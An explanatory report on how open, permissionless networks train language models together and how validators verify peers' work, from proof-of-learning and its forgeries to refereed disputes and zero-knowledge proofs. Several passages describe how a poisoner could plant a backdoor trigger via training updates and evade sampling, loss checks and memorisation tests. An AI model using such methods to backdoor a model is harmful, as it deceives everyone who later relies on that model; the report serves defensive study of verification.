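# Verification, incentives and poisoning in permissionless training networks

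## How an open training network works and how it can be cheated

A permissionless training network is a set of computers that belong to different people and train one AI model together over the internet. Anyone who follows the network's protocol (its published rules and software) may join without approval or an identity check. Other participants know a contributor only by a cryptographic key, and the network usually pays for accepted work in cryptocurrency. So far the models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

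Companies normally train large AI models in data centres, on thousands of chips linked by very fast connections, which few organisations can afford. Permissionless networks try to pool hardware that already exists elsewhere. The best-known result is Covenant-72B, a model from early 2026. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) described it as a standard language model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

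Unlike a network whose operator owns every machine, a permissionless training network has to guard against owners who cheat as well as machines that break. It has to determine whose work to accept, and what to pay for it, without knowing who the owners are.

### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion of them. The loss measures the model's prediction error on a sample of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly against its gradient, and training consists of many such steps.

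In a data centre, machines exchange gradients after every step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that, so in an open network each peer (a participant that contributes training work) trains alone for a while and sends only the net result. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round that runs as follows.

Every peer starts from the same version of the model. A newcomer first downloads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state at one point in training. The peer then trains for 30 steps on text that the protocol has assigned to it, within a fixed window of 20 minutes. Next it subtracts the parameters it ended with from those it began with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, the change that it proposes to the shared model:

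Δₖ = θ − θₖ

Here θ is the shared model at the start of the round, and θₖ is peer k's copy after local training. The peer compresses this update more than 146-fold and uploads it to a cloud storage folder that the other participants can read.

Now a validator, a participant that checks or scores the work of peers, tests a sample of the uploads. Its main measure is the LossScore: how much one peer's update lowers the loss on a sample of data. The validator selects at most 20 updates for aggregation, which means combining them into one change to the shared model. In the simplest case aggregation is an average:

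new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

R is the number of selected updates and α is a step size, which was 1 for most of the run. Suppose the model had a single parameter, set at 2.00, and local training moved it to 1.90, 1.94 and 1.86 for three peers. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14, which average 0.10, so with α = 1 the new value is 1.90. Each peer downloads the selected updates and does the same arithmetic, so they all get the same new model. Everything except local training took about 70 seconds a round. The validator's scores then determine each peer's pay.

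Validators cannot test every update. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) reports on Templar-1B, an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each round merged the updates of the 15 top-ranked peers, but the validators could measure the LossScore of only five. They accepted most of the merged updates based on the sender's record in earlier rounds and quick checks of format, timing and whether the peer's copy of the model was up to date.

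### Splitting the data or splitting the model

In the round above, every peer holds the whole model and trains it on different text. This method, called data parallelism, suits a network whose peers come and go. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, point out that an average can include any number of participants and treats them all alike, and that every machine has a full copy of the model. Data parallelism also makes checking easier, because a validator can apply any peer's update to its own copy and measure the change in loss. In an early version of the Templar system, the copies could drift apart, and its designers struggled to tell whether a difference in loss came from the peer's work or from the drift. The drawback of data parallelism is that each peer needs enough hardware to train the whole model. Peers in Covenant-72B were expected to have at least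 eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rules out almost anyone with a gaming PC.

Pipeline parallelism splits up the model. Each peer holds only some of the layers, the successive blocks of calculation a text passes through, and sends its intermediate results to the next peer. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run that used this method to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. The layers were divided into seven stages, with several machines holding a copy of each. A coordinating program passes each piece of text through one machine per stage, and the seventh stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers. No contributor can measure how its work affected the loss without the rest of the chain,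 and a wrong intermediate result feeds into every later stage. Pluralis, the company behind the run, let contributors hold only the five middle stages and ran the first and last itself. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on verifying this kind of training, argues that paid decentralised training depends critically on trustworthy nodes, whereas most research has focused on bandwidth and dropouts.

### What the blockchain does

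A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single computer can secretly alter an entry. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B used Bittensor, a blockchain that hosts separate markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rule. A new participant registers a key on the blockchain and posts credentials that let others read its storage folder. Validators post scores for participants and lock up tokens, called stake, which serve as a deposit and as voting weight. The network pays participants according to those scores in newly created tokens, called its emission. The blockchain also provides a shared clock, which Templar-1B used to check whether an upload had arrived within the short window at the end of each round.

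All the training happens off the blockchain. Peers compute on their own chips, the updates sit in commercial cloud storage, and validators measure LossScores on their own machines. A ledger entry therefore proves that a validator posted a certain score at a certain time, but not that the peer deserved it. In Templar-1B, the validator with the most stake also had sole responsibility for naming the peers whose updates counted and supplying checkpoints to newcomers.

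Psyche, Nous Research's training network on the Solana blockchain, divides the work in much the same way. Nous's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator program on the blockchain that keeps the list of participants and supplies the randomness used to assign work, while contributors train and exchange updates among themselves.

Using a blockchain doesn't settle who controls a network, either. Covenant AI, which made Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026. Covenant's founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied having the power to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

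### Who may join

Many training runs over the internet are whitelisted, meaning they admit only contributors whom the organiser has approved. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, is the standard example, although its launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute through the company's own platform. Jaghouar and colleagues count 30 compute sponsors, with every machine on one private network. Psyche's first run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, had a blockchain from the start but was also whitelisted, on what Nous Research called a permissioned testnet. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that later runs operate "with no human intermediary", but the phrase refers to who coordinates a run, not who can join it.

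Templar-1B's organisers did not control who registered or what hardware participants used, and they believe it was the first truly permissionless pre-training run of a language model. Covenant-72B was also permissionless and trained a model 60 times larger. On average, 24 peers submitted updates in each round and 17 had theirs merged.

Pluralis-8B falls in between. Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless, and anyone could ask to join, but a central service called the Authorizer screens newcomers. It can check their memory and connection speed, verify that they run unmodified software, and require them to authenticate. It then issues a short-lived credential, which the operator can decline to renew. The operator can therefore bar an identity, whereas in a network without screening, a peer with a ruined reputation can register a new key. The run also relied on Pluralis's own machines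 throughout. Full openness is still hard to combine with scale. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, which announces distributed training at a hundred billion parameters, lists permissionless participation among the things its developers intend to demonstrate.

### Five kinds of cheat

A lazy peer tries to get paid without doing the work. It can submit random numbers in the right format, which cost almost nothing to produce, instead of using electricity and chip time to train. Snewin gives this example in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* when describing Node-0, an earlier Pluralis run whose only verification was a weak check on the integrity of the contributor's code. A more careful lazy peer trains on half of its assigned text and collects the full rate. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) warns that poor incentives lead to this kind of free-riding and also to adverse selection,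 in which diligent peers leave first because they have higher costs but earn no more than idle ones.

Peers have to publish their updates so that others can merge them, and a copier exploits this. It waits for a good update, downloads it, and posts it under another key before the deadline. The copy scores as well as the original when tested alone, but it adds no new learning to the model.

A third way to earn extra pay is to register many times. One operator with one machine can hold ten keys and upload the same update under each. This is called a Sybil attack, and it makes counts of participants in a pseudonymous network unreliable. Lidin and colleagues counted registration slots in Covenant-72B and found at least 70 unique peers. They treat this as a lower bound because slots can change owners. But if one operator held several slots, the count would include that operator more than once,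 so the true number of separate contributors could be higher or lower than 70.

The lazy peer, the copier and the operator with many keys all want payment, so money can deter them. Cheating stops being worthwhile once a cheat can expect to lose more in pay and deposits than it saves in computing costs. The expected loss depends on how often the network catches cheats.

The saboteur wants the run to fail, perhaps because they are a competitor or hold a grudge. If the third peer in the one-parameter example sends −30 instead of 0.14, the average becomes about −9.95 and the parameter jumps from 2.00 to 11.95. Templar-1B guarded against this by rescaling every update to the same size before merging, but its designers concede that a single bad update can still get in before the system lowers the sender's weight. A broken machine can send the same numbers as a saboteur, so engineers use the term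 "Byzantine peer" for any peer that may behave arbitrarily, whether through malice or fault.

The poisoner needs the run to succeed, since a hidden flaw is worthless in a model that nobody uses. The usual aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs except when a particular comment appears in the file. A poisoner can do all the assigned work and earn full pay while exploiting the small deviations that any practical check has to allow. Nous Research, whose own checks compare the results of peers doing the same work, warns that lax thresholds would open training to "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". It thinks experiments are needed to find out how far that influence could go.

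Fines work less well on saboteurs and poisoners because the gain they hope for lies outside the network, which cannot measure it or set a deposit to match. A well-funded attacker may treat the lost stake as an expense.

### Three questions about an update

There are three separate questions to ask about a peer's update: did the peer carry out the prescribed computation, did the update improve the model, and is the update safe, in the sense of carrying no hidden flaw? To see how they differ, suppose the protocol tells a peer to run 30 training steps on slice 17 of the training text.

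| What the peer does | Prescribed computation? | Useful? | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs 30 steps on slice 17, which happens to be mostly junk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs 60 steps, on slice 17 and another good slice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs 30 steps on slice 17, where an attacker has planted pages that create a backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends nothing but zeros | No | No | Yes |

Some real peers probably behave like the one that runs 60 steps. In the Templar-1B paper, Lidin and colleagues object to methods that only verify prescribed steps, because a peer may depart from those steps and do better. For the first half of that run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of peers at the default workload. The designers suspect that peers were processing more than the default 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per round, or tuning their settings.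 They could not measure how much text each peer used, so this remains an inference. If it is right, a validator that required each peer's work to match an exact re-run of the prescribed steps would have rejected some of the best work in the network.

The planted pages are harder to detect. A validator who re-runs the 30 steps on slice 17 gets the same poisoned update and passes it. Measuring the loss on ordinary text does not expose the poisoning either, because the trigger does not occur in the sample and the loss falls as it should.

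## Checking training logs and re-running samples of the work

The simplest way to check whether a peer did the prescribed computation is to repeat it. The peer logs periodic checkpoints, the order in which it used the data, and its training settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, runs the logged steps on the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating all of the training would double the computation, so the verifier repeats only some of the segments between consecutive checkpoints. How well this works depends heavily on which segments the verifier picks and how close a match it requires.

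### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol. They had two uses in mind: settling who really trained a stolen model, and checking work that a model's owner has farmed out to untrusted machines. The log holds the model's weights (its parameters) every k steps, the index of every data point used in each step, a cryptographic fingerprint of that data, and the settings. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it, which stops anyone else from copying it and claiming it first. The verifier then works as follows:

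1. It checks the starting weights. They must look like random draws from the declared distribution, or come with a proof of their own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved over each segment, and ranks the segments within each epoch (one full pass through the training data).
3. It re-runs the few segments per epoch with the largest movement.
4. It measures the distance between its own result and the logged checkpoint, and rejects the log if any distance exceeds a threshold δ.

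Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes in the model's weights because honest training mostly proceeds in small steps. Someone who attaches a fake training history to a real model has to jump from one to the other, and that jump should be unusually large.

The threshold has to lie between two measured quantities:

largest honest re-run error < δ < d_ref

The re-run error is the distance between an honest trainer's checkpoint and the verifier's repetition of the same segment. The reference distance, d_ref, is the distance between two models that independent parties trained from scratch on the same data. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the error after a single step was about 0.1% of d_ref. When Jia and colleagues repeated all 78,000 steps in one go, from the same start and with the data in the same order, the error reached about 95% of d_ref.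 Segments have to be short because the full repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would have.

### Why honest machines disagree

Chips store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1000. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001.

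A graphics chip splits long sums among many units working at once, and the split depends on the chip and its software. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing these effects, notes that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the low-level work differently. Training compounds the differences because each step starts from the slightly different weights the last one produced.

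Software can remove some of this variation. *DiFR* (2025), which covers checking the output of finished models, notes that suitable routines give identical results if the model, software and device stay fixed. A permissionless network can't keep the device fixed. In Jia and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error only to about 57% of d_ref, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help on a larger neural network.

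Shorter segments keep re-run errors down but add work for the trainer, who has to fingerprint the model's state at each comparison. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured these errors in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and found that they grew with the number of layers and steps between comparisons, but stayed within an acceptable tolerance. When the same system checked a finished model's output in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the errors were large enough for attackers to exploit.

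### What forgers did with the tolerance

Any tolerance wide enough to allow for honest rounding errors also admits some dishonest results. Jia and colleagues argued, mainly from experiments, that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced forgeries that took less work in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forger has somebody else's finished model and needs a false history that leads up to it. The forgery exploited the tolerance together with the forger's freedom to alter the training data. On CIFAR-10, it passed and took less time than the honest run of 78,000 steps when the false log had roughly 1,000 to 4,000 steps. It still took less time when the forger had the slowest of four chips and the honest trainer had the fastest.

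Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) thought this attack was weaker than it looked because it relied on loose settings that the verifier, not the forger, should choose (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). The attack failed when the segments and tolerance were ten times smaller. They then found two flaws that did not depend on those settings.

- The tolerance was a fixed number, whatever the size of the update under test. A forger exploiting this does no training at all. Each false checkpoint costs less than one forward pass (running a batch of data through the model once), whereas honest training costs about three such passes for every step. Fang and colleagues put their forgery at more than 40 times cheaper than Zhang and colleagues', and it passed even when the verifier re-ran every segment.
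- The choice of segments was predictable. A forger who knows that the verifier will re-run the five largest updates in each epoch has to do honest work only on those five.

For the first flaw, Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update. It rejected all the forgeries known at the time and still accepted an honest model trained with steps 100 times smaller than usual. They could not prove that it would stop future forgeries, and concluded that nobody can without a better theory of how deep learning converges. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a forgery-resistant proof-of-learning among its unsolved problems. Fang and colleagues also looked for a history that took little computation to produce and was made entirely of genuine training steps, but they didn't find one, and the successful forgeries all exploited weaknesses in the checking.

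Open training networks are less vulnerable than the critiques might suggest. A peer in Covenant-72B doesn't start with a finished model to justify, and the protocol assigns its training text and starting checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues grant that a verifier who knows the dataset in advance can easily defeat their attack. The fixed tolerance and the predictable choice of segments to check would be just as harmful in a training network, but its designers can avoid both.

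### Tolerances since then

Recent designs tie the tolerance to what they are measuring. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, built a system for scientists who verify one another's training runs. Their error measure is a ratio:

error = (distance from the re-run's end to the logged end) / (distance the re-run moved)

If the peer skips a segment and logs the same checkpoint at its start and end, the error is exactly 1, however small the honest update would have been. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model, re-runs segments of that training, and usually allows ten times the largest error it measures.

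One of their three small test models was an image classifier whose calculations do not repeat exactly on a graphics chip. For this model, the calibration gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case a forger computed 35 of a segment's 50 steps and faked the rest, and the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. In a network that pays for work, a tolerance like that lets a peer skip 30% of the steps and still collect full pay. The tolerance was also too tight for some honest runs of the same classifier, about 3% of which failed the check. None of the models had more than about 500,000 parameters, so these figures should not be applied to language models, although the need to calibrate on the right hardware still applies.

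*TAO* (2025) gives each mathematical operation in the network its own tolerance, based on theoretical limits on rounding error and on the errors observed on real chips. This avoids a single global threshold, which would have to be loose enough for the noisiest operation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses no tolerance. It makes every machine add numbers in the same order so that honest results match to the last bit.

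### The arithmetic of sampling

Random selection fixes the second flaw if the peer commits to its log before the draw. In SciCheck's design, the peer publishes a fingerprint of its checkpoints on a ledger, and the draw uses a number that doesn't exist at that point, such as the fingerprint of the next block. The peer can't alter the log afterwards or predict which segments will be drawn.

Suppose the verifier re-runs each segment with probability p, independently of the others, and always recognises a fake when it re-runs one. A peer that faked n segments gets caught with probability

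1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, a peer that fakes one segment has a 5% chance of being caught. The chance rises to about 50% after 14 faked segments and to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, after 60. If each Covenant-72B round counted as one segment, a peer that faked every round would reach 60 in about 21 hours.

A verifier can also draw a fixed number of segments. If a share s of the run is fake and the verifier draws k segments, it catches the peer with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Drawing 29 segments gives a verifier at least a 95% chance of catching a peer that faked a tenth of its work, whether the run had 300 segments or 300,000.

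Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula by experiment, drawing ten segments per run. With 10% of each run fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35% of the runs get through, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the model. Almost all the excess was due to chance in which segments were drawn. With 30% fabricated, 2–4% got through, against a predicted 3%, and with half fabricated, none did. The researchers also noticed that if a fixed number of draws is spread over a run, the peer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest. Giving every segment an independent chance of being checked avoids this.

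Sampling works better against lazy peers than against poisoners. A lazy peer has to cheat often to save much work, which gives the checks many chances to catch it. Someone who plants a backdoor by tampering with a single segment can be caught only if that segment is sampled, and the chance of that was between 1.5% and 12% in Nguyen and colleagues' runs. Whether a 5% chance of being checked per segment deters even a lazy peer depends on the penalty.

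Repeated checks also raise the risk of falsely accusing an honest peer. If 5% of segments are re-run, a peer working at Covenant-72B's pace would face about 100 re-runs a month. If rounding pushes one honest segment in a thousand over the threshold, that peer has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false accusation in the month. This gives operators a reason to loosen the tolerance, which also makes cheating easier.

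### Testing for memorised data

Re-running takes a lot of resources for large models, because the verifier needs hardware that can train them. Inspecting the peer's reported statistics would take far fewer, but a dishonest peer can copy those from genuine training. Nguyen and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors on logs containing such copied statistics. Given one fabricated log and one honest log, the detectors ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

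Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, test the checkpoints themselves. They wanted auditors to be able to confirm which data a developer had used, and they call any protocol for this a Proof-of-Training-Data. Their main test relies on a side effect of training: for a while afterwards, a model predicts the text it has just trained on a little better than comparable text it has never seen. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

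M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

If the peer really trained on a passage during a segment, M should jump between the checkpoint before the segment and the one after it, whereas an invented checkpoint produces no jump. Computing losses takes less compute than training, and a small sample is enough. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, run on 1% of the data, use 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

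They found the effect in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained themselves and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, as the steps shrank. The test detected logs that joined two separate runs and logs with artificial checkpoints placed between two real ones.

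It can also help detect a peer who does only part of the work. Choi and colleagues simulated trainers who skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. From the share of passages without the expected jump, they calculated an upper limit on how much the trainer could have skipped. The limit was close enough to the true amount to distinguish even small omissions from honest work. A high limit doesn't prove cheating, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to re-run.

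Extra data is harder to detect because a verifier cannot test for passages it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the memorisation test did not detect it. An unusually large change in the weights pointed to that segment, and re-running it revealed the addition. But they concede that all their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct edits to the weights, and that either could plant a backdoor.

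### A validator that shadows one peer

IOTA, a pipeline-parallel design for Bittensor from the company Macrocosmos, builds re-running into the training itself. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe a validator that picks a peer at random and copies its state when the network synchronises. The validator then takes in the same intermediate results as the peer and repeats its forward and backward passes (the backward pass computes the gradients). It compares its outputs with the peer's by cosine similarity:

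cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Small rounding differences hardly change it. It also ignores scale, so a peer that sent every output at double its proper size would still score 1 unless a separate check measured magnitude.

Peers do not know when a validator is following them, so they cannot work honestly only at those times. A peer that passes earns a score for each backward pass it completed, and the score expires after a fixed time. But a validator has to do as much computing as the peer it follows. If five validators each follow one of 100 peers at a time, every peer has a 5% chance of being followed in a given period, and the arithmetic above applies.

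Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme prevents peers from improving on the training method, because a validator can only confirm steps it can reproduce. The scheme also assumes that the validator is honest, as do the other re-run checks. Jia and colleagues assume a trusted verifier, and Nguyen and colleagues leave dishonest verifiers to future work. None of these designs gives a peer that did the work correctly a way to contest a false report of a mismatch.

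## Settling disputes between peers, and cryptographic proofs of training

An honest peer could contest a false report if a neutral party could check the disputed work, but a neutral party rarely has the resources to repeat a training run. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) solved this problem for ordinary programs with a method called refereed delegation. A client gives the same job to several servers and can always identify the right answer if at least one of them is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

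The method works because two servers that start from the same state and end with different results must have a first step on which they differ. To find it, the referee compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of the servers' intermediate states. If the hashes match at the halfway point, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the disagreement, and about twenty rounds are enough for a program of a million steps. The referee then carries out the one disputed step to see which server got it wrong.

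*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype that did this for Windows programs on live cloud servers. Several blockchain systems now use the same idea. Arbitrum, for example, processes transactions away from the main blockchain, which acts as referee if someone disputes a result.

### How Verde finds the disputed operation

Verde, which Arun and colleagues built at the company Gensyn, adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. The state of a training run includes the parameters and the running averages that the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) keeps for each parameter. Hashing this state takes about 15 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so doing it after every step would be slow. Peers instead save a limited number of checkpoints and add more closely spaced ones only if there is a dispute.

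Suppose two peers train the same model for 8,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 400 steps, and their final hashes differ. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the search might go like this:

1. Both peers send their 20 hashes. These match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both peers reload the checkpoint from step 4,800 and re-run the next 400 steps, this time hashing every 20 steps. The hashes match at step 5,060 and differ at step 5,080.
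3. They re-run those 20 steps and hash each one. The hashes match after step 5,071 and differ after step 5,072.
4. They re-run step 5,072 and record every operation in it.

Each peer has re-run 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 steps, or about 5.3% of the job. In general, with N checkpoints per level, the share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With 100 checkpoints per level it falls to about 1%, but storing the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model then takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

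Even one training step is too much for a weak referee, who would have to download a whole checkpoint and hold it in memory. Verde therefore breaks the step into individual operations, such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the peer records what it was, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The peer then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the records and repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one is left. The peer has already sent this last hash for the step, so it cannot invent a different set of operations once the dispute has begun.

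The referee looks for the first record on which the peers differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both peers accept. The referee obtains the inputs and performs the operation itself only if both peers applied the same operation to the same inputs and reported different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the referee can break very large operations into smaller ones.

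Running the referee on a blockchain is harder, because Ethereum's built-in computer has no native support for floating-point numbers, the format used for model parameters. Arun and colleagues leave a blockchain-based referee to future work.

### If all the peers are dishonest

Verde's guarantee fails if none of the peers on a job is honest. If they submit different wrong results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining wrong result. If they agree on a wrong result in advance, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it.

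In a Sybil attack, one operator can control both peers on a job. If an operator holds 30% of the keys in a large network that assigns each job to two keys at random, it would get both copies of a job 9% of the time. With three peers per job, it would get all three copies only 2.7% of the time, but the network would do all its work three times. Arun and colleagues also warn that peers who rent machines from the same data centre might suffer the same fault. They add that a network has to pay peers for taking part in disputes as well as for the original work, which is a matter for its system of deposits and fines.

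### Making different chips agree to the last bit

Verde needs honest peers to get identical results. Otherwise two honest peers with different chips would end up in a dispute, and the referee would find against one of them over a rounding difference. Gensyn's RepOps library prevents this by fixing the order of addition. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum, and RepOps adds its terms in the same order on every machine. The entries don't affect one another, so a chip can still calculate them in any order or all at once.

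Differences also come from sources other than addition. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default. RepOps makes all chips follow one convention, which can mean copying the behaviour of the least capable chip.

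Arun and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much longer large matrix multiplications take with RepOps. They report under 30% in their introduction, but their benchmarks show about 35% on one Nvidia chip and 60–70% on another. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Two peers doing the same job with RepOps on A100s would therefore use about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run.

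Those tests used a single chip and 32-bit numbers. Large models usually train on many chips with 16-bit numbers, where the slowdown is much greater. Donaghy and colleagues used a newer version of RepOps to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On one eight-chip machine, reproducible training with 16-bit numbers was 12 times slower than a well-optimised ordinary run. Using 8-bit numbers for much of the work reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times. On all 48 chips, the slowdown was about five times, partly because slow connections held back the ordinary run more. At that rate, two peers doing the same job would use more than ten times as much chip time as one ordinary run.

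Gensyn trained Open-1B on a cluster it controlled, not in an open network, but the run shows that reproducible training works across many chips. Gensyn published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single computer, even one without an Nvidia chip, and should get exactly the published hash. Replaying the whole run this way is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

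For a network like Covenant-72B, duplicating the work is a larger obstacle than finding the disputed step. A job there would be one round of 30 steps, so the search would be quick. But if two peers did every job, 20 peers would produce only ten different updates per round. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* proposes that one peer does the whole job and another re-runs only one randomly chosen interval, with a fine for cheating that far exceeds the pay. This avoids most of the duplication, but like other random sampling, it catches cheating only in the part it checks, so it is weak against someone who tampers with a single segment.

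### What Gensyn runs now

Gensyn no longer operates an open training network. It has archived RL Swarm, its test system for training models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on computers across the internet. Its November 2026 documentation states that "No official swarms are running at this time."

Gensyn has shifted its attention to prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Its homepage is titled *machines that predict the future*, after the company's current mission. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes a live market, Delphi, in which AI models can decide which bets have won. The relevant technology, REE, uses RepOps to run trained models so that anyone can reproduce their output exactly. Gensyn also uses Verde in Judge, its system for checking evaluations made by AI models, but neither product trains a model.

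Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* applies this to a bet. The market's creator looks up the relevant facts, adds them to a prompt and runs the chosen model in REE, which issues a receipt. Someone who repeats the run can confirm that the model gave that answer to that prompt, but not that the creator supplied the right facts. Reproducibility also depends on the software version. One REE update changed the last bits of a common operation's output, so some older receipts now fail when checked with the current release.

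### Proofs that need no second peer

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a peer's work without repeating it or relying on another peer. The peer does the computation and produces a small file, the proof, that is quick to check and practically impossible to produce for a false claim. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim is true, so the peer can keep its model and data secret.

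*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a cryptographic proof system for training. The peer first commits to a dataset and a model by publishing values that tie it to both without revealing either. It then uses Kaizen to prove that it produced the committed model by training correctly on the committed data.

These systems turn training into arithmetic on whole numbers within a very large but finite range. This avoids rounding disputes, although the proof then covers a whole-number version of training and not the floating-point version that chips normally run. Each matrix multiplication becomes an equation between polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1), and the verifier tests it at randomly chosen points. A test at a random point works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than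 d points. The chance of a false equation passing one such test is therefore at most

d / (number of possible points)

The chance that a false claim passes a check at a random point is effectively zero, because there are about 2²⁵⁴ possible points. Some functions in a neural network are hard to express as addition and multiplication. For these, the peer shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table of correct values. Kaizen produces a proof for each training step and merges it with the proof for all the earlier steps, so the final proof stays small however long the training run is.

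Checking the result takes about a tenth of a second, but producing the proof takes far longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Kaizen's published times as 882 seconds of proving per training step, or about 15 minutes, plus 218 seconds for commitments. The test model was VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Arun and colleagues wrongly attribute the 15-minute figure to a 125-million-parameter network. They estimate that a proof requires at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. At 10,000 times, one second of training would take nearly three hours to prove.

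Kaizen would have needed more than seven hours to prove 30 training steps of its small test model. Covenant-72B is about 7,000 times larger than that model, and its peers had 20 minutes for 30 steps. Merging the proofs doesn't reduce the work of proving, because a peer that proves every step must do work proportional to the number of steps (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025).

Proofs have become faster since then. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) took 70 seconds per step for a 12-million-parameter recurrent network, a type that processes text one piece at a time. Kaizen used a different type of network, so the two times are not directly comparable.

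*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached models of up to 13 billion parameters by proving a much smaller job, LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains small matrices added to them. For one step on a single example, proving took two to four minutes on one A100 chip, and the commitments took another three to nine minutes. A verifier could check the result in under four seconds. This could suit a network that pays for fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover training all of a model's parameters from scratch, and real training steps use far more than one example.

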